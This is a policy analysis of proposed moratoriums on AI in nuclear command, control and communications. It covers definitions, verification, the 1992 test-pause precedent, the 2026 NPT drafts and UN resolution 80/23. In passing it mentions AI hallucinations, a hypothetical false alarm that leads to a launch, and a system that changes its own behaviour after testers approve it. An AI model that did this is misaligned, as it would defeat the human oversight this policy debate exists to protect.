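A promise to keep AI out of NC3 would mean different things in different countries. Su and colleagues note that in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure. A Chinese negotiator might promise in good faith to keep neural networks out of NC3 and still see no reason to remove one from a warning satellite's ground station.

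Negotiators would also have to define AI. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, defines it fairly clearly as systems trained on large datasets, as opposed to those that follow pre-programmed rules. That would cover the 2029 detector and an LLM adviser, and exempt the alert thresholds in use today. But it would also cover a small network that removes noise from a radar signal. Negotiators would probably want an exception for such tools, and a state could then try to pass off a more powerful model as one of them.

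The pause would need a starting point as well. Admiral Correll of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). The command does much besides NC3, so his statement does not show that the American warning system contains a neural network. But Saltini asked states to stop integrating such models, which leaves open whether they would have to remove any already in place. If they did not have to, the pause would favour whichever state had integrated them fastest.

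### The test pause of 1992

Saltini cites the American halt to nuclear testing as a precedent. In this account, the pause led American weapons scientists to rely more on computer simulations and on subcritical experiments, which involve no nuclear explosion. These substitutes later made it easier for the United States to support the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

The comparison supports her on one important point, because it suggests that a voluntary pause can last for decades without a treaty in force. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, although the treaty has never entered into force. It still lacks ratification by nine states, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification. During an AI pause, states could also rely on the rule-based software and human analysts that already do the work.

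However, the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests by 1992, so it knew that its weapons worked. An AI pause would come much earlier in the technology's development. States would not yet know what they were giving up, and each might fear that a rival would find out first.

Other countries can also detect a nuclear explosion from far away. The treaty's International Monitoring System picks up shock waves in the ground, sea and air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive material. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, the system is fully operational and works better than its designers envisaged. The Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) explains that the system might still miss a very low-yield explosion, and that inspectors cannot demand a visit to a suspected site until the treaty enters into force.

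Even this small gap has caused a serious dispute. The United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020, which China denies. In May 2026, American diplomats asked the nuclear-weapon states to clarify what their testing moratoriums cover. The Arms Control Association considers that question long settled, because the treaty bans any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" (Arms Control Association, *Inside ACA*, 2026).

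A neural network in a warning centre gives off nothing that a foreign sensor could detect. Technicians could delete it before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. Inspectors with enough access to find it might also learn the system's weaknesses, so even a compliant state would have reason to keep them out. Russia is wary of openness in general. In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, quoted in strategicsimplicity's *Messages from Moscow*, it warned that an "ill-considered policy" on transparency could increase strategic risks.

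The test pause therefore shows that states can keep a promise for a long time when others can check most of it. It is much weaker evidence that they would trust a promise nobody can check.

### A pause without inspectors

An unverified pause could still reduce the danger, because one state's restraint removes one source of false alarms even if its rival cheats. Suppose immature AI in the warning systems of two rivals gives each a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake. The combined risk is about 2 in 1,000. If one state keeps to the pause and the other cheats, the risk falls to 1 in 1,000, which is better for both than no pause.

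That benefit could disappear if restraint increased other risks. A well-tested model might have exposed a false alarm that the older system missed. The state that paused might also fear it was falling behind and put its forces on higher alert to compensate.

States' temptation to cheat depends partly on whether Saltini is right about the technology. If today's models are as unreliable as she says, a government that secretly installs one mainly endangers itself, and its generals have reason to object. As models improve, cheating becomes more attractive, but the argument for the pause weakens. An unverified pause is therefore most likely to hold early on, while officers still distrust the models. The main danger is that leaders will come to trust the models before they are reliable enough.

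Other countries could see some parts of a unilateral pause. The US Congress controls military spending, and in 2024 it declared as American policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. It could go further and refuse to fund neural networks in specified warning systems. Such a law would be public, and a president could not repeal it alone, though secret programmes might evade it. Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, also wants legislation because he considers national policies and executive orders, which can be changed, inadequate. China and Russia have no legislature that could offer outsiders a comparable assurance.

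### Rand's case against the NPT route

Saltini proposed that the NPT meetings where she hoped to prepare the moratorium include focused sessions on deep learning in nuclear decisions, with outside experts. She thought the P5 already had some common ground, since each had separately stressed the importance of human judgement. In July 2024, according to IFSH's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, she spoke about AI in NC3 at an event with about 80 attendees, held alongside the treaty's preparatory meeting in Geneva.

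Rand (2024), a researcher at Stanford, worries in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* about the many calls for AI talks made at the same Geneva meeting. She does not address Saltini's moratorium by name, but she objects to bringing AI into official nuclear forums where states are already deadlocked.

She fears that states would link AI to their other disputes. Russia has repeatedly refused arms control talks with the United States, saying it cannot separate them from the war in Ukraine. Similarly, a state might refuse to discuss AI in its command system until a rival gave up missiles that threatened its retaliatory forces. Governments would then find it harder to reduce the AI risk, without coming any closer to settling the missile dispute.

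She also worries about hype. Diplomats who speak vaguely of a revolutionary technology may convince their governments that they must not fall behind, which would encourage the arms race the diplomats hoped to prevent. Governments that want to lead in AI may also stay away from talks that seem designed to restrict innovation.

Rand prefers a separate forum with technical experts and a narrow agenda. Her model is the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which grew out of a review conference for another treaty. She suggests starting with topics such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification, and agreeing on terms and tests for particular uses. The results could later go to the NPT meetings. Some states might also reduce risks on their own, without a formal agreement.

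Her point about vagueness applies less to Saltini, who named both a technology and the systems she wanted to keep it out of. But Rand considers AI in nuclear command too "contentious and amorphous" for the first talks. This is a fair political warning, but a forum that left the subject out would do little about the danger Saltini describes.

Those politics have also affected Rand's model. She acknowledged in 2024 that the expert group still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. In November 2026, UN talks on such weapons ended in a watered-down agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

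Alvira (2025) offers a third view in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*. She wants to keep AI on the NPT agenda because the treaty's meetings help to set norms and would lose touch with reality if they ignored it. But she expects the nuclear-weapon states to resist open discussion of their command systems, so she would start with the benefits of AI for the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, which check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. Cooperation on safeguards might build some trust, but she does not expect it to lead to talks on NC3 unless governments develop the political will.

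### What happened to the AI text in 2026

The NPT review conference that Saltini had been aiming for met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. None of the reported drafts called for a pause. They dealt with human control, and the conference did not adopt even that language.

| Draft | Language on AI and human control |
|---|---|
| First draft, 6 May | Human control over nuclear weapons at all times |
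| First revision, 13 May | Added the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Second revision | "Full and effective" human control, and efforts to reduce AI risks |
| Third revision, 21 May | Only a general mention of talks on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies |
| Final draft, 22 May | Nothing on AI in nuclear command |

The table combines the Arms Control Association's reports with accounts from Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) and Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026). Sethi and Samudra write in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (2026) that the early wording had unusually broad support. The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea all endorsed some version of it. Russia called the reference unnecessary. Rauf writes that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts.

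Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip, but the evidence supports a narrower reading. Only Russia reportedly objected, and it said in its national report to the conference that human judgement plays a decisive role. The United States likewise promised in its report to keep a human in the loop. Russia may accept the principle but not want the other NPT parties to hold it to a common text.

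The conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet, named the wording on Iran's nuclear programme as a very important reason. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on the wording and Iran refused to accept it. So there is no sign that AI prevented consensus, as Rand had feared it might. But she was right that the conference was a poor place to make progress on AI, since Viet gave up the AI text, among other things, while seeking agreement.

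Support for the pause on nuclear tests fared better. The United States tried to remove language favourable to the test-ban treaty, but the final draft called on nuclear-weapon states to uphold their testing moratoriums. Decades of agreed texts and a large majority of states backed the testing language, and a moratorium on AI would start without either kind of support.

The treaty's next preparatory meeting is in 2028 and its next review conference in 2031, so Saltini's original route offers little for the next two years. The P5 also meet separately in the P5 Process. They met in Casablanca in spring 2026, but Liang and Flatoff (2026), in *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, saw no sign of progress.

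### The vote in the General Assembly

Supporters of human control had more success in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text over the objections of nuclear-armed states. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice. It also expressed concern that hallucinations, intrusions and shorter response times, dangers Saltini had described, could lead to accidental nuclear use.

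The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The table shows their positions as RSIS reports them.

| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text ignored the potential benefits of AI for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
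| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states' reasons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out AI risks beyond NC3 and differences in how states manage and disclose their systems |
| India | Abstained | None reported |

The resolution is not binding, and it asked for much less than a moratorium. A government could comply with it and still install an LLM, as long as people kept control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised human control in 2022, so their vote does not mean they rejected the principle. Their stated reason still makes a moratorium harder to agree, because they would have to forgo the benefits they wanted the text to mention. Russia's reason, taken at face value, leaves room for talks among the P5.

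Not all of these states oppose every UN text on military AI. A companion resolution on AI in the military domain passed by 167 votes to 5. According to the United Nations, the only nuclear-armed states that voted against it were Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. None of the other five abstained. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that in 2025 it warned of a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". This objection is much broader than the one about benefits, and better drafting would not remove it.

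Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the companion resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI. Kimball judged such exchanges inconclusive. Resolution 80/23 also put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether states have voted on a further text.

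### Treaties and smaller steps

Some campaigners think these setbacks call for a stronger agreement. On 16 July 2026, the assembly behind the Rome Declaration called for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The word "reckless" makes the proposal easier to support, but no government would describe its own system that way, so negotiators would still have to decide which models, uses and tests the word covered.

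Kimball was more specific in a speech to the same assembly two days earlier. He wants software that assists with early warning kept physically disconnected from launch authority, and he does not want AI-assisted software to choose targets for nuclear war plans or propose new ones during a nuclear conflict. The regular reports his association wants from nuclear-armed states would go to a standing group of government experts. He prefers a binding agreement but would accept coordinated action.

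Kimball's bans would be easier to define than a pause on "high-risk" models, because they prohibit particular functions however good the model becomes. They would stop an LLM from choosing nuclear targets but not from advising a leader to wait or retaliate. They would not have prevented the launch in the 2029 scenario, because people acted on the false alarm. Outsiders also could not easily confirm that two systems were disconnected or that a state's report was complete.

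In his European Leadership Network reply to the Rome Declaration, Gryazin argues that states can build confidence while they negotiate. He points out that governments can reduce and eventually eliminate stocks of warheads, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology already used in intelligence, planning and cyber operations. Voluntary exchanges could establish habits that a later treaty might build on. He suggests that the P5 develop a common agenda on human control, communication about AI incidents, and the treatment of AI-generated assessments in warning systems.

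That order makes sense because states that cannot agree on how to report an AI incident are unlikely to agree on inspections. But the NPT drafts suggest that small steps can fail too. Elbahtimy notes that the second revision still listed the lowest feasible alert levels and agreements on notification and data exchange, which are close to what Gryazin recommends. By the third revision, the P5 only had to "explore voluntary measures".

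Su and three SIPRI colleagues offer a way to make such talks more concrete. In their October 2025 report, they suggest that nuclear-armed states work in pairs or larger groups to identify specific features of AI systems that they find destabilising. One possible feature is a system's ability to change its own behaviour after testers have approved it. Another is a direct link from a warning model to a system that raises alert levels. Two governments could agree that such features are dangerous without agreeing on what AI is or revealing whether they own a system that has them.

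This would help with the lack of benchmarks that Su described in 2024. It might also produce a narrower pause, on systems with the attributes both sides fear most. But rivals may fear different attributes. American officials might worry about a Chinese model that recommends launching on warning, while Chinese officials might worry more about an American model that tracks mobile missiles. Each side would then be asking the other to give up something it valued. SIPRI's paper suggests forums that include both nuclear and non-nuclear states, such as the summits on responsible military AI, though Kimball says these lack American, Russian and Chinese support.

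### Signs that a pause could work

Supporters of a pause could test a definition before negotiations begin. They could give officials from each of the P5 the same descriptions of 30 imaginary systems, from a radar noise filter to an LLM that drafts retaliation options, and ask them separately which ones the pause would stop. Diplomats could use the wording if nearly all the answers matched. If officials disagreed mainly about systems that detect missiles or give advice, the definition would have failed for the systems that matter most.

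A mock inspection could show whether verification is possible. Engineers would build a dummy warning centre with no real secrets and, in some trials, hide a neural network among its ordinary programs. Inspectors would then look for it with only the limited access that a real state might allow. If each visit had an independent 30% chance of finding the network, five visits would have about an 83% chance. But if the hosts could remove the network before every visit, the chance would be close to zero, so the trials would have to include hosts who try this. A separate team should also use the inspectors' notes to try to deceive the warning system, because no nuclear state would accept an inspection method that helped an enemy do so.

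Two rivals, such as the United States and China, would show political progress if they announced the same pause on the same named systems for a fixed period and then renewed it. Even without inspections, that would go well beyond their 2024 statement on human control. The most convincing sign would be a government cancelling an AI warning project that its own armed forces wanted, and not reviving it after hearing rumours that a rival had gone ahead.
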